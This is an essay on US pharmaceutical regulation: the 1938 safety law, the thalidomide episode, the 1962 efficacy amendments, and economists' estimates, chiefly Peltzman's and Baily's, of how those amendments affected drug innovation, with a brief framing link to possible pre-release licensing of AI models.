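# What pharmaceutical efficacy regulation did to innovation, and what that implies for AI

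## Drug approval in the United States before and after 1962

In the United States, a company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. The company must show that the drug is safe and that it has efficacy, meaning that it does what the company claims under the stated conditions of use. The safety requirement dates from 1938, and the Kefauver-Harris amendments added the efficacy requirement in 1962. Economists, pharmacologists and political scientists have argued ever since about whether those amendments deprived patients of useful drugs. Their argument now matters for AI, because a government that required developers to test their models and wait for permission to release them would be using the same basic design.

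### The 1938 law and its clock

The safety requirement followed a mass poisoning. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, made with a toxic solvent. Cavers (1939), in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, reported that the firm had checked the mixture only for appearance, flavour and fragrance, and that it killed at least 73 people and perhaps more than 90. The FDA could seize the stock only because the label called the product an "elixir", which properly means a solution in alcohol, and the product contained no alcohol.

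The U.S. Congress (1938) closed that gap the following June by passing the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Before selling a new drug across state lines, a company now had to file a new drug application (NDA) with reports of its safety tests, the drug's composition, the manufacturing methods and the proposed labelling, but it did not have to show that the drug worked.

Under the statute, if FDA officials did nothing, a company's application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing and the drug went on sale. Officials could postpone that date by writing to the company before then, but no further than the 180th day. To block a drug permanently, the government had to offer the company a hearing and issue a refusal before the application took effect. Later accounts differ on how long the FDA had to object. *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), by the political scientist David Seidman,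 gives the default of sixty days, while *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), by the economist Sam Peltzman, gives the maximum of 180.

In practice, reviewers could also stop the clock by declaring an application incomplete and listing its deficiencies. The company then had to gather more material and resubmit. Frances Kelsey, who joined the FDA as a medical officer in 1960, recalled in an FDA oral history that a reminder went out on the fifty-ninth day of every application, for fear that somebody "asleep at the switch" would let a drug through, which she understood had happened once.

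The FDA gave some consideration to efficacy in the 1950s. George Larrick, who became its commissioner in 1954, testified a decade later that a dictionary definition of "safety" would have taken insulin and nitroglycerin off the market. For lifesaving drugs, therefore, the FDA considered whether a drug worked when deciding whether it was safe enough. Seidman, who quotes the testimony, adds that this attention was limited because the agency could not require evidence of efficacy in a new drug application. Comparisons of drug approval before and after 1962 still have to account for this earlier efficacy regulation.

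### Kefauver, thalidomide and the politics of 1962

The campaign for a stronger law began as a complaint about money. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee opened hearings on the drug industry in the Senate's antitrust subcommittee. In Peltzman's summary of the account that emerged there, a company could alter an existing drug just enough to earn a new patent, then promote it with exaggerated claims to doctors who did not pay for what they prescribed. A former medical director of a drug company told the senators that drug firms, unlike those in most industries, "market so many of their failures". Kefauver wanted much shorter patents, lower prices, curbs on marketing, and proof of efficacy (Hooper and Henderson, *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, 2024), but his proposals made little headway.

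The thalidomide disaster revived stalled proposals for stricter drug laws. Thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe since about 1957, caused severe deformities, often missing or shortened limbs, in more than 10,000 babies whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. The William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States in September 1960. Supervisors at the Food and Drug Administration assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, their newest reviewer, because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review. Kelsey found that the company's claims went beyond its evidence, which included about thirty doctors' reports, many of them closer to testimonials than to studies. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* describing nerve damage in patients on the drug. She later asked how it might affect a fetus, and Merrell had no adequate data. The application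 was still pending when the German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide in November 1961, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March.

The old law, with some help from luck and a stubborn reviewer, had kept thalidomide off the American market, but many American patients still received it. The 1938 Act exempted drugs meant for investigation by qualified experts. Seidman reports that Merrell used this exemption to distribute more than 2.5 million tablets to 1,200 physicians, who passed them to about 20,000 patients, 624 of them reportedly pregnant. Time's *The Thalidomide Disaster*, written as the story broke, put the number of doctors at 1,231, up from earlier estimates of around 100. Kelsey had seen a list of only thirty or forty. Merrell had told some of the others that the drug would soon be on the market and that they didn't need to worry much about keeping records.

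Those missing records make the harm hard to count. The FDA's official count was 17 affected births, and in about half of them the mother had obtained the drug abroad. Scientific American's *Sixty Years Later, and Thalidomide Is Still With Us* reports that the writer Jennifer Vanderbes has since found about 100 living survivors, and that more than a third of the doctors the FDA interviewed in August 1962 had never contacted the patients they gave the drug to. The official count therefore looks too low. Many of those patients did not know that the pills were experimental, and no federal rule required anyone to tell them. When a senator asked about consent that summer, Larrick replied that it was "up to the doctor".

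Kefauver pressed newspapers to cover the story. By Hooper and Henderson's account, President Kennedy went within weeks from opposing the senator's bill to calling it too weak. Congress passed it unanimously, according to an FDA history. The final law kept the requirement to prove efficacy but contained no price controls and no cut in patent life.

Hooper and Henderson argue that thalidomide was no reason to require proof of efficacy. Thalidomide worked as a sedative; its problem was safety, which the 1938 law already covered. They have a point about the efficacy requirement. The FDA's standard reply is that no drug is safe unless it is effective, since a useless drug cannot justify any risk. But that supports weighing efficacy in a safety decision, which the agency was already doing for the drugs where it mattered most. Hooper and Henderson are wrong, however, to treat efficacy as nearly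 the whole reform. Much of the 1962 law dealt with the experimental use of drugs, and that part was directly connected to thalidomide.

### What changed, all at once

The text of U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962), which became law on 10 October, contains several distinct reforms:

- Companies had to supply "substantial evidence" that a drug has the effect claimed for it, which the law defines as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts.
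- The FDA gained control over testing in people. It could demand the results of animal tests before human trials began, signed undertakings from the doctors running them, and records of what happened. Those doctors had to obtain their subjects' consent, except where they judged this infeasible or against the patient's interests.
- Automatic approval ended. A drug could go on sale only after the FDA had actually approved it.
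- Advertisements for prescription drugs had to include a true summary of side effects, contraindications (circumstances in which a patient should not take the drug) and effectiveness.
- Manufacturers faced stricter production standards, wider factory inspections and a duty to report what they learned about a drug after approval. The FDA could also withdraw a drug for lack of efficacy, which led to a re-examination of older products.

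The 1962 law kept the old 180-day limit but changed what happened when the FDA missed it. The agency had 180 days either to approve an application or to offer the company a hearing, but a missed deadline no longer put the drug on the market. Peltzman writes that Congress removed the time constraint, which is right in effect, although the law still set a deadline. The current rules in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, still use both of the old time periods. The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether an application is complete enough to review, and a 180-day review period follows.

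Because these changes arrived together, a study that compares the years before and after 1962 measures their combined effect. The economist Henry Grabowski adds in *Drug Regulation and Innovation* (1976) that the FDA's safety reviews also seem to have become stricter, partly because a drug was no longer approved by default if the agency did not object. The thalidomide disaster presumably also made companies, doctors and officials more cautious, and would have done so regardless of what Congress did.

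Hooper and Henderson take Peltzman's estimate that the 1962 amendments cut the flow of new drugs by more than half, present it as the effect of efficacy regulation, and argue for dropping the efficacy requirement. But the amendments also added controls on human testing and ended automatic approval. If much of the loss came from those changes, dropping proof of efficacy would recover only part of it, and a simple before-and-after comparison can't be used to measure how large that part is.

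### From the laboratory to the market

The amendments produced a sequence that is still recognisable. A company first studies a compound in the laboratory and in animals. It then files an investigational new drug application (IND) containing the results and a plan for testing in people. Human trials can begin once the IND is in effect.

FDA regulations, not the statute, divide these trials into three phases. Phase 1 usually involves a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, and establishes how the body handles the drug and what dose people can tolerate. In phase 2, researchers give the drug to perhaps a few hundred patients who have the disease, looking for the first signs of efficacy and for common side effects. Phase 3 involves several hundred to several thousand patients. Researchers typically assign them at random to the new drug or to a comparison, either a placebo or an existing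 treatment, so that a difference in outcomes reflects the drug and not the kind of patient who received it. The company submits the results of all three phases in the NDA, and phase 3 normally supplies most of the "substantial evidence".

How substantial the evidence must be is a matter of judgement. A statistical consultant to the FDA told Seidman that none of the tests the consultant had examined would pass if the agency applied the highest standards.

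The files grew enormously. Seidman reproduces page counts that an official of the drug company Parke-Davis gave for its own submissions:

| Year | Product | Pages submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | Epinephrine preparation | 27 |
| 1948 | Expectorant | 73 |
| 1958 | Another new drug | 430 |
| 1962 | Norlestrin, a contraceptive | 12,370 |
| 1968 | Ketamine, an anaesthetic | About 72,000 |

These figures, which critics of the amendments like, are weaker evidence against the amendments than they seem. They describe five different products, and a contraceptive that healthy women will take for years invites more scrutiny than a cough remedy. The file also grew about twenty-nine-fold between 1958 and 1962, when the old law was in force for all but the last weeks, but only about sixfold between 1962 and 1968. Kelsey's recollections do support the general trend. Thalidomide's NDA filled four volumes,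 each about the size of a big-city telephone book, and later applications ran to 150 or 200. She attributed only part of this growth to the extra detail needed to establish safety and efficacy.

### Two kinds of error

A regulator deciding whether a drug may go on sale can make two kinds of error. A type I error is approving a drug that should have been refused, and a type II error is refusing or delaying one that should have been approved. With a fixed body of evidence, a stricter standard reduces type I errors but increases type II errors. Better evidence can reduce wrong decisions of both kinds, but gathering it takes time, and delaying a good drug is also a type II error for patients who need it now.

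The victims of a dangerous drug can usually be identified, whereas someone who dies for want of a drug still in testing usually never learns that it existed. As a result, according to Grabowski, officials face serious consequences for approving a drug that turns out to be dangerous, while delay and lost innovation harm other people. This incentive is a reason to expect a regulator to be too cautious, but it does not establish how cautious the regulator was or how much of that caution was excessive.

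Whether allowing or banning a drug is an error also depends on what the drug is for. Seidman's article opens with an FDA lawyer's remark that thalidomide would be on the market if it cured leukaemia. Doctors now use thalidomide and closely related drugs to treat multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Selling it to pregnant women as a sedative was a catastrophic type I error, but permanently banning every use would have been a type II error.

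### Fewer drugs, later drugs, different drugs

The amendments could have affected innovation in three ways, which people on both sides of the dispute tend to run together.

Requiring proof of efficacy may reduce the number of new drugs, because some compounds, particularly those for rare diseases, will no longer earn back the cost of testing. Part of any reduction is intended, since the rule is supposed to remove ineffective drugs, so a lower count is a loss only to the extent that good drugs disappear too. Peltzman points out that the rule could also lead to more new drugs. If doctors had learned to distrust new medicines, reliable certification might raise demand for them and so encourage companies to develop more.

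The same drugs may arrive later, which would harm patients who are ill during the wait. Or companies may develop different drugs, moving their research towards conditions where efficacy is quick and cheap to prove, or away from the minor variants that Kefauver complained about.

A yearly count of new drugs cannot separate these effects, as a made-up example shows. Suppose companies would have introduced 40 drugs a year without the law. If the law eliminates a quarter of them, the count falls to 30 and stays there. If it delays each drug by two years, the count drops to zero for two years and then returns to 40, although patients still get every new drug two years later than they would have. If it redirects research, the count can stay at 40 throughout while the drugs themselves change.

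The 40 in that example is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the rule. Nobody observed this for the United States after 1962. The number of new drugs might have fallen anyway because chemists had already made the easier discoveries. FDA officials favoured this explanation, known as research depletion, in the 1970s. Estimating delay requires a different counterfactual, the date on which a particular drug would otherwise have appeared, and estimating redirection requires guessing at projects that companies never started.

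Researchers have mostly built these counterfactuals by projecting earlier American trends forward or by looking at countries that did not change their rules at the same time. Isolating the effect of the efficacy requirement would mean comparing the actual United States with one that adopted everything in the 1962 amendments except that requirement, and American data contain no such case.

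## Peltzman's 1973 estimate of drugs lost to the 1962 law

Sam Peltzman, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, made the best-known attempt to estimate what would have happened without the 1962 amendments. From 1951 to 1962, companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (NCEs) a year, meaning drugs made of a single compound never marketed before. From 1963 to 1970, the average was 16.1. Peltzman concluded that the amendments caused the entire decline, and that the net harm to patients was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on their drug purchases.

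The findings caused a political row before the journal article appeared. Milton Friedman publicised them in a *Newsweek* column and, according to Reason's *Trends* (1973), even suggested abolishing the FDA. Senator Gaylord Nelson responded with hearings, which ran from 5 February to 14 March, according to the catalogue entry for the Subcommittee on Monopoly's *Competitive problems in drug industry* (1973). FDA officials testified first. Peltzman testified on the last day and faced what Seidman calls "rather hostile interrogation", though he later told Reason, a sympathetic magazine, that he "had a lot of fun, given the odds" (*Spotlight*, 1976).

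### Forecasting the drugs that never came

In Peltzman's model, the number of drugs companies want on the market grows with the sales they expect. Because development took about two years before 1962, they have to judge the future market from sales at the time they start. Each year they close only part of the gap between the number of drugs they want and the number they have, because closing it faster costs more.

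Suppose companies want 1,000 drugs on the market and have 940. At the rate of adjustment Peltzman estimated, 0.672, they introduce about 40 in the next year and leave the other 20 for later. The full equation is:

n = −2,990 + 471.4X + 45.6P − 0.672N

- n is the number of NCEs introduced in a year.
- X is the logarithm of the number of prescriptions sold outside hospitals, averaged over three years centred two years earlier.
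- P is the logarithm of consumers' spending on physicians' services, adjusted for inflation and averaged in the same way. It is there because people use drugs and doctors together.
- N is the number of NCEs introduced from 1945 up to the previous year. Its sign is negative because a larger existing stock leaves a smaller gap to fill.

Peltzman estimated these numbers from 15 annual observations covering 1948 to 1962, and the equation accounts for 80 percent of the variation in that period. A given percentage rise in prescriptions has about ten times the effect of the same percentage rise in spending on physicians' services, whose coefficient is not clearly different from zero.

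The model also implies that sustained innovation requires a growing market, because once companies have the stock of drugs they want, only further growth gives them a reason to add to it. If spending on physicians stayed flat, prescriptions would have to grow by about 6 percent a year to support 40 new drugs annually, assuming the model uses natural logarithms.

Peltzman estimated how many drugs would have been introduced without the law by putting the actual post-1962 figures for prescriptions and physicians' services into the equation and letting the stock of drugs grow by the predicted number each year. The forecast averaged 41 new drugs a year, almost the same as the average before the law. Actual introductions fell short by 25 a year, or about 200 drugs by 1970, and Peltzman attributed the entire shortfall to the amendments.

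He supported this with a second equation, which compared 42 categories of drugs in 1960–62 instead of following the total over time. It predicted that introductions in 1963–70 would be 106 percent of their 1960–62 level, but they were actually 43 percent. The equation explains only 14 percent of the differences between categories, however, so it adds little support. A rough comparison with Britain also supported his estimate.

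### Causes outside the equation

This method attributes to the amendments everything that the market variables fail to explain. The shortfall is more than ten times its standard error, so a run of bad years is unlikely to explain it, but the forecast could still be wrong.

The most serious omission is the difficulty of finding new drugs. Peltzman wanted to include the wages of research staff relative to those of production workers but could not find continuous data. The partial data he found suggest that wages were not the problem, since chemists' salaries rose by 50.2 percent between 1961 and 1970, while the hourly earnings of production workers in the drug industry rose by 52.6 percent. But research can become more expensive even if pay does not rise, because each success may take more chemists, compounds or time.

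A footnote in Peltzman's article shows that this was happening well before the law. Research spending per new drug, adjusted for inflation and counting combinations and new dosage forms as fractions of a drug, was rising by 14.8 percent a year before 1960, fast enough to double every five years. In 1965–69 it averaged about twice what it would have been on that trend. This extra doubling is the best evidence in the article that something new happened after 1962, and more expensive testing is an obvious possible cause. But the forecasting equation leaves out the earlier trend, which was itself a large supply-side change. If companies could not keep raising their research budgets fast enough to offset it, introductions would have fallen even without the law.

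The equation may allow for some research depletion by accident. Peltzman interprets the negative coefficient on N as companies filling a gap in the market. The coefficient would also be negative if each discovery left fewer to be made, and we cannot tell from the data which explanation is right. The forecast may therefore already include depletion at the pace of the 1950s, but it would not include faster depletion in the 1960s.

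Introductions of new drugs fell from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before Congress passed the amendments, and FDA officials told Nelson's subcommittee that the amendments therefore had not started the decline. Peltzman answered that his equation accounts for nearly all of this fall. In the model, introductions drop after a burst of new drugs has almost closed the gap, and recover once the market has grown enough to reopen it. If so, 1962 was the bottom of a cycle, and without the amendments companies would soon have been introducing more than 40 drugs a year again.

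The size of the estimated shortfall depends heavily on that recovery. If introductions had stayed at 27, the shortfall after 1962 would be about 11 drugs a year instead of 25. The equation's close fit to the slump is weak support for the recovery, because Peltzman chose the coefficients to fit those same years. A fairer test would have been to estimate the equation on data up to 1958 and check whether it predicted the slump. The article reports no such test, though with only 11 observations it might not have shown much.

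### Putting a value on the missing drugs

A fall in the number of drugs is no loss if the missing ones were useless. To test whether they were, Peltzman used consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay for something and what they paid. He reasoned that doctors who believed exaggerated claims would order too much of a new drug at first and cut back as they learned what it was worth, so the size of the cutback would show how much money they had wasted.

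Suppose a new drug costs $5 a prescription and doctors order 100 prescriptions in its first year. They value the first at $15, and the value declines steadily to $5 at the hundredth. The apparent surplus is half of $10 times 100, or $500. After four years' experience they decide each prescription is worth $2 less than they had thought, so they order 80. The surplus is now half of $8 times 80, or $320.

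With hindsight, the last 20 prescriptions in the first year cost more than they were worth. The loss rises from nothing on the eightieth to $2 on the hundredth, for a total of $20. The drug's real benefit in its first year was therefore $300, which is the $320 it would have provided to well-informed buyers minus the $20 wasted.

If a law requiring honest claims cut the number of such drugs launched each year from ten to four, it would save $20 of waste on each of the ten, or $200. But patients would lose six drugs worth $320 each, or $1,920, for a net loss of $1,720. The law would produce a net gain only if the waste were much larger or the six lost drugs were mostly bad.

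Peltzman applied this reasoning to sales figures from a national panel of pharmacies. New drugs introduced in 1964–69 won a smaller share of their markets than those introduced in 1960–62, at about the same price relative to older drugs. If this was because advertising had misled doctors before and they were now better informed, sales of the earlier drugs should have declined as doctors learned the drugs' shortcomings. But the 1960–62 drugs held 8.3 percent of prescriptions in their categories both one year and four years after introduction, although their relative price had slipped a little.

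Peltzman therefore put the waste in the first year at only $0.4 million, against a surplus of $43 million. He then added up the benefits of each year's new drugs over all the years people would use them, discounting future benefits at 10 percent a year. The total was $491 million for a typical year's drugs before the law and $82 million afterwards. The difference is about $400 million, or about $330 million if a drug is useful for only 15 years. Less competition from new drugs also raised prices, which added about $50 million to the loss. Americans were spending about $5 billion a year on prescription drugs, hence the comparison with a 5 to 10 percent tax.

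These amounts are much less certain than they look. Consumer surplus depends on how strongly buyers respond to price, and the data hardly settle that. Buyers seemed fairly insensitive to price when Peltzman used price to predict market share, but ten times as sensitive when he used market share to predict price. He took the midpoint between the two slopes, which gives a loss of $420 million a year before any allowance for waste. Using each slope separately in the same formula, with sales unchanged, gives about $2.6 billion or about $230 million. His estimate is towards the cautious end of that range, and even the lowest figure is a loss. But the range is too wide to support a figure as exact as 5 to 10 percent, and Peltzman warned readers to treat the estimates as orders of magnitude.

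He also estimated the loss another way, using the rise in research costs, and got $523 million. This estimate uses the number of missing drugs from the original forecast, so any error in the forecast would affect it too.

### Whether sales measure medical value

Doctors choose prescription drugs, while patients take them and mostly pay for them. At the hearings, Nelson asked Peltzman whether he was claiming that market demand determined a product's scientific value. Peltzman said no, but told the senator to "turn that around," arguing that a drug that was truly a significant advance ought to sell better than the average one. Nelson replied with the example of a drug that doctors prescribed often even though most experts said they should hardly have used it.

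Some evidence supports Peltzman's version. The Office of Health Economics' *Canberra Hypothesis* (1975) describes a study of the new drugs introduced in Britain between 1957 and 1970 that found a significant correlation between therapeutic merit and sales. This shows that sales were not arbitrary, but it doesn't establish that a drug with twice the sales did twice the good, which is closer to what the surplus calculation requires.

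The bigger difficulty is that doctors may not learn whether a drug works. Seidman points out that doctors generally learn little from experience unless they run large controlled experiments. Many patients recover without treatment, and a doctor who has given them a useless drug may credit the drug. Steady sales could then mean either that doctors judged the drug correctly at first or that they never discovered their mistake, and Peltzman's method would show no waste in either case.

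Peltzman's best reply is a group of 16 drugs from 1960–62 that, by his reading, the American Medical Association (AMA) considered ineffective or no better than cheaper alternatives. Their market share fell by an average of 12.9 percent a year over the next three years, so doctors were learning, but not very fast. A drug losing share at that rate still has about two-thirds of its original share after three years. These 16 drugs also started with an average share of 8.7 percent, higher than the 7.5 percent for all the new drugs in the sample.

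Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins raised a more technical objection in a 1975 comment in the *Journal of Political Economy*. As Grabowski summarises it, they argued that changes in total demand cannot show what individual doctors learned. Some doctors might trust the advertising and prescribe too much of a new drug, while others might distrust it and prescribe too little.

In a version of the earlier example, one group of doctors orders 100 prescriptions and another orders 60, when both should order 80. After four years, both order 80. Total sales are 160 throughout, so Peltzman's method shows no waste. But the first group wasted $20 and the second missed $20 of benefit. Reliable information from a regulator could have prevented both losses.

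According to Grabowski, Peltzman accepted the criticism in principle but replied that in practice it did not bias his main finding that the costs far exceeded the benefits. He had already estimated the cost of unpredictable sales in his original article, at $10 million for a year's new drugs before the law and $7 million after it. But that estimate uses the total sales of each drug, so opposite mistakes by doctors prescribing the same drug still cancel out. The criticism does undermine the claim that waste was trivial. However, the hidden mistakes would have to cost hundreds of millions of dollars to reverse the overall result, and nothing in Grabowski's account suggests that the critics had measured them.

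### What the experts thought of the drugs

Because his estimate depended so heavily on the judgement of ordinary doctors, Peltzman looked for better-informed judges. He began with hospitals, whose committees often restrict which drugs their doctors can prescribe. One year after introduction, the new drugs of 1960–62 had 14 percent of sales in their categories outside hospitals but less than 6 percent inside. For drugs introduced after the law, the figure was about 5 percent in both places. Hospitals had apparently been slow to adopt the earlier drugs rather than better at judging them, since after four years they had doubled their purchases of these drugs, to nearly 12 percent. The first-year figures are therefore weak evidence that the law had brought other buyers up to the hospitals' standard.

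He next checked the lists of drugs that two states would pay for under their public assistance programmes. Illinois listed 31 percent of the NCEs from 1946–62 and 27 percent of those from 1964–70. California listed 43 percent and 29 percent. If the FDA had been screening out poor drugs, the states should have listed a larger share of the later ones. Dropping the most recent drugs, which might have had less time to get onto the lists, did not make the later group look better.

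The AMA's published evaluations are more favourable to the law. Peltzman deliberately read them harshly, counting any drug with unproven benefits as ineffective and setting apart those that were no better than a cheaper alternative:

| Introduced | Drugs evaluated | Ineffective or unproven | No better than a cheaper drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–62 | 80 | 8 | 8 |
| 1964–70 | 94 | 2 | 7 |

The doubtful share fell from 20 percent to just under 10 percent. A difference this large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive. Peltzman set it aside after estimating the money involved. He put the saving at no more than $139 million a year, or $56 million once he allowed for the tendency of ineffective drugs to lose sales. He also estimated that waste consumed about a third of the benefit of new drugs both before and after the law, which meant that the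 amendments had reduced waste only by reducing the number of drugs. He wrote that an arbitrary quota would have produced much the same data. That goes too far, because the share of drugs in the "ineffective or unproven" column fell from one in ten to about one in fifty, which is what a working efficacy requirement should produce, even if the money saved was modest.

A larger problem is that Peltzman did not estimate the waste on combinations of existing drugs, explaining that the calculation would be extremely difficult. Besides NCEs, companies had been introducing about 298 other new products a year before 1963, most of them combinations, and this fell to about 94. The AMA was "extensively critical" of combinations, as Peltzman notes, because it thought doctors should choose the individual ingredient a patient needed. He did favor the law in one respect, by assuming that patients lost nothing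 when combinations disappeared. But together these products sold about as much as the NCEs did, and an expert would have looked there first for money wasted on ineffective medicine.

### All drugs or only the important ones

The FDA's main defence at the hearings was that Peltzman should have counted only important new drugs. Its officials said the number of these had been fairly stable for 22 years. If they were right, the law had mostly eliminated less important drugs.

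Peltzman later objected that the FDA's criteria for importance were highly subjective. The agency's record bears this out. Grabowski collected four lists of important drugs that government officials had produced between 1971 and 1974. The 1971 list has 21 important drugs for the year 1959, and the 1974 list has four. The annual averages work out as follows:

| | 1951–62 | 1955–62 | 1963–70 |
|---|---|---|---|
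| All NCEs (Peltzman) | 41.5 | 42.8 | 16.1 |
| Important drugs, 1971 list | 12.8 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| Important drugs, 1972 list | 6.4 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| Important drugs, 1973 list | 7.4 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Important drugs, 1974 list | 6.3 | 4.4 | 4.3 |

On every list, introductions of important drugs fell by between a fifth and a third after 1962, compared with 61 percent for all NCEs. The FDA was partly right, since the decline was much steeper among drugs it considered minor. But it was wrong to tell senators in 1974 that the rate for important drugs had been more or less constant since the mid-1950s, which was true only on the list it had drawn up that year.

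Peltzman used prescription data, rather than anyone's opinion of a drug, to test whether companies had dropped only their minor products. If they had, the average remaining drug should have sold better than before. He found instead that each successful NCE captured about 0.1 percent of all prescriptions both before and after the law, and that the combined share of a year's new drugs fell from 1.58 percent to 0.57 percent.

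That result depends on leaving out diuretics and oral contraceptives. Peltzman excluded them because companies had essentially invented both categories just before 1960, so there were no older drugs to compare them with. With these included, the combined share fell only from 1.77 percent to 1.18 percent, a decline of one-third, which is about the same as the largest decline in the FDA's lists. Peltzman argued that the later contraceptives and diuretics were offshoots of discoveries made before the law, and the combined share did drop to 0.36 percent in 1967–70. Even so, the value of new drugs probably fell by less than their number did, at least in the first years after the law.

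At the hearings, Nelson repeatedly challenged Peltzman to name one significant drug that Americans were missing. Peltzman mentioned two heart drugs on sale in Britain but refused to argue about pharmacology. He said his estimate also covered drugs that companies had never developed, which nobody could name. Nelson replied that Peltzman then had no case. The demand was unreasonable as a test of the statistics, but it was a fair reaction to an estimate of losses that nobody could inspect. FDA officials declared that the benefits of regulation far outweighed its risks, but they did not try to measure either.

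### How much depends on the forecast

The economist James Jondrow had reached the opposite conclusion in a doctoral dissertation the year before. Grabowski reports that Jondrow and Peltzman found similar rates of ineffective drug use before 1962. Jondrow counted reduced spending on ineffective drugs as the law's benefit and higher research costs passed on to patients as its cost, and he found that the benefit was much larger. The main difference is that Jondrow gave no value to drugs that never reached the market. Peltzman included them, and their lost value outweighed everything else in his estimate.

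The President's economic report to Congress nevertheless cited Peltzman's numbers in 1975, according to Reason, and economists still build on them, including Mulligan (2022) in *Peltzman Revisited*. Seidman quotes a more doubtful economist, who worked for a federal review panel in the 1970s and thought the available evidence did not allow "firm judgments" about the amendments' overall effect on consumers.

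Grabowski thought the arguments about valuation mattered less than the cause of the decline. If most new drugs before 1962 were effective, and the amendments more than halved the number of new drugs and more than doubled development time, then the costs would probably exceed the benefits however one valued them. The AMA's ratings give fair support to the claim that most of the drugs were effective, at least for NCEs, since 64 of the 80 passed even on Peltzman's harsh reading. The claim that the amendments more than halved the number of new drugs rests on a forecast from 15 annual observations, with no term for the rising cost of discovery.

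## Britain as a comparison for the fall in research productivity

Peltzman's forecast could not separate the effect of a stricter law from the effect of drugs becoming harder to discover. One way to separate them is to compare American companies with companies in a country that had the same science but looser rules. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, chose Britain and concluded that the 1962 amendments had roughly doubled the cost of each new drug in the United States. They measured R&D productivity, the number of new drugs that companies discover and introduce per dollar of research spending, rather than the number of new drugs per year. American companies were spending several times more on research while introducing fewer drugs, so their productivity fell even faster than the number of new drugs per year.

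### Five explanations for one decline

Economists, officials and company scientists had proposed five explanations, and more than one could be true:

- FDA regulation made drugs more expensive and riskier to develop. In the 1950s about one in three drugs that entered human trials reached the market, but by the 1970s fewer than one in ten did. Richard Crout, who ran the FDA's drugs bureau, accepted that regulation cuts innovation: "Indeed it does. It must." Grabowski and Vernon (1979), in *The Impact of Regulation on Industrial Innovation*, quote the remark.
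- Companies had only stopped introducing worthless or trivial drugs, so nothing of value had disappeared.
- Research depletion had set in after the rapid discoveries of the 1950s.
- Thalidomide had made companies and doctors more cautious. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate subcommittee that companies would have tested fewer adventurous drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".
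- Safety science had improved. A scientist at the drug company Eli Lilly argued that firms would have adopted the new, costlier tests for toxicity and birth defects anyway, to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits.

Grabowski and colleagues rejected the idea that only worthless drugs had disappeared. Companies introduced 233 new chemical entities (NCEs) in 1957–61 and 76 in 1967–71, a fall of 67 percent. The new products' share of all drug sales fell proportionately slightly more, from 20 percent to 5.5 percent. Like Peltzman's sales figures, this suggests that companies had dropped more than their minor products, but it does not prove that the missing drugs worked.

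Research depletion is harder to dismiss. Alexander Schmidt, the FDA commissioner, told senators that many important drug groups already contained many similar drugs, which left fewer useful ones to find. Consistent with this, Cohen, Katz and Beck (1975), in *Innovation and Foreign Investment Behavior of the U.S. Pharmaceutical Industry*, report that introductions of new drugs fell sharply between 1957–62 and 1963–67 in nine categories, including antihistamines, corticosteroids and obesity drugs, but not among antibiotics or cancer drugs. They concluded that companies were abandoning fields that already had good treatments. But as Grabowski and colleagues point out, it is presumably easier to prove that an antibiotic works than that many other kinds of drug do, so an efficacy requirement could produce a similar pattern.

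### Baily's equation and its missing depletion

The economist Martin Baily published the first statistical attempt to separate regulation from depletion in 1972, a year before Peltzman's article. Baily used a production function, an equation relating what an industry produces to what it puts in. As Grabowski and colleagues reproduce it, the equation is:

log(N/E) = 4.708 − 1.337D − 0.0385P

- N is the number of NCEs that American companies discovered and introduced in a year.
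- E is their average research spending, adjusted for inflation, four to six years earlier.
- D is 0 up to 1961 and 1 from 1962, and represents regulation.
- P represents depletion. It is the average number of new drugs introduced per year between seven and thirteen years earlier, on the reasoning that a rich period of discovery leaves less to find.

Because the equation uses natural logarithms, the coefficient on D means that regulation cut productivity by a factor of e^1.337, or about 3.8. Each new drug therefore cost about 3.8 times as much as it would have without the 1962 change, at a given level of depletion. The coefficient on P means that productivity fell by about 4 percent for each extra drug in the earlier yearly average. Both effects were statistically significant, and the equation explained 95 percent of the variation between 1954 and 1969.

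When Grabowski and colleagues added data for 1970 to 1974, the depletion coefficient shrank from 0.0385 to 0.003 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The regulation coefficient grew from 1.337 to 2.26, which would mean regulation had made new drugs almost ten times as expensive. They tried several other versions of the equation, and depletion performed poorly in all of them.

The annual drug counts in Cohen and colleagues' paper suggest why. For 1969, Baily's depletion measure covers 1956 to 1962, when companies introduced an average of 44 new drugs a year. For 1974, it covers 1961 to 1967, when the average was only 23. According to Baily's coefficient, that drop should have more than doubled productivity in five years, but productivity kept falling. The measure treats a few years with few new drugs as restoring the supply of discoveries, as though undiscovered drugs grew back. Its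 failure is therefore weak evidence about whether research depletion was real. But it does make the 3.8 figure unreliable, because the estimated effect of regulation depends so heavily on how the equation handles depletion.

### Why Britain could serve as a control

Comparing the United States with Britain was a way to allow for depletion without measuring it. Before 1963, British companies only had to register a new drug with the Ministry of Health. A committee classified drugs already on sale, and the National Health Service could discourage doctors from prescribing those of "unproven value". After thalidomide, a new Committee on Safety of Drugs began reviewing safety before sale, which the FDA had been doing since 1938. Britain did not require formal proof of efficacy until its Medicines Act took effect in 1971. Until then, companies also submitted their plans for human trials voluntarily.

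The non-regulatory explanations should have applied to both Britain and the United States. Researchers in both countries could read about the same discoveries and use the same safety tests. Thalidomide had been on general sale in Britain, so British companies and doctors had at least as much reason for caution as Americans did. If productivity fell further in the United States, the difference in rules was a plausible cause.

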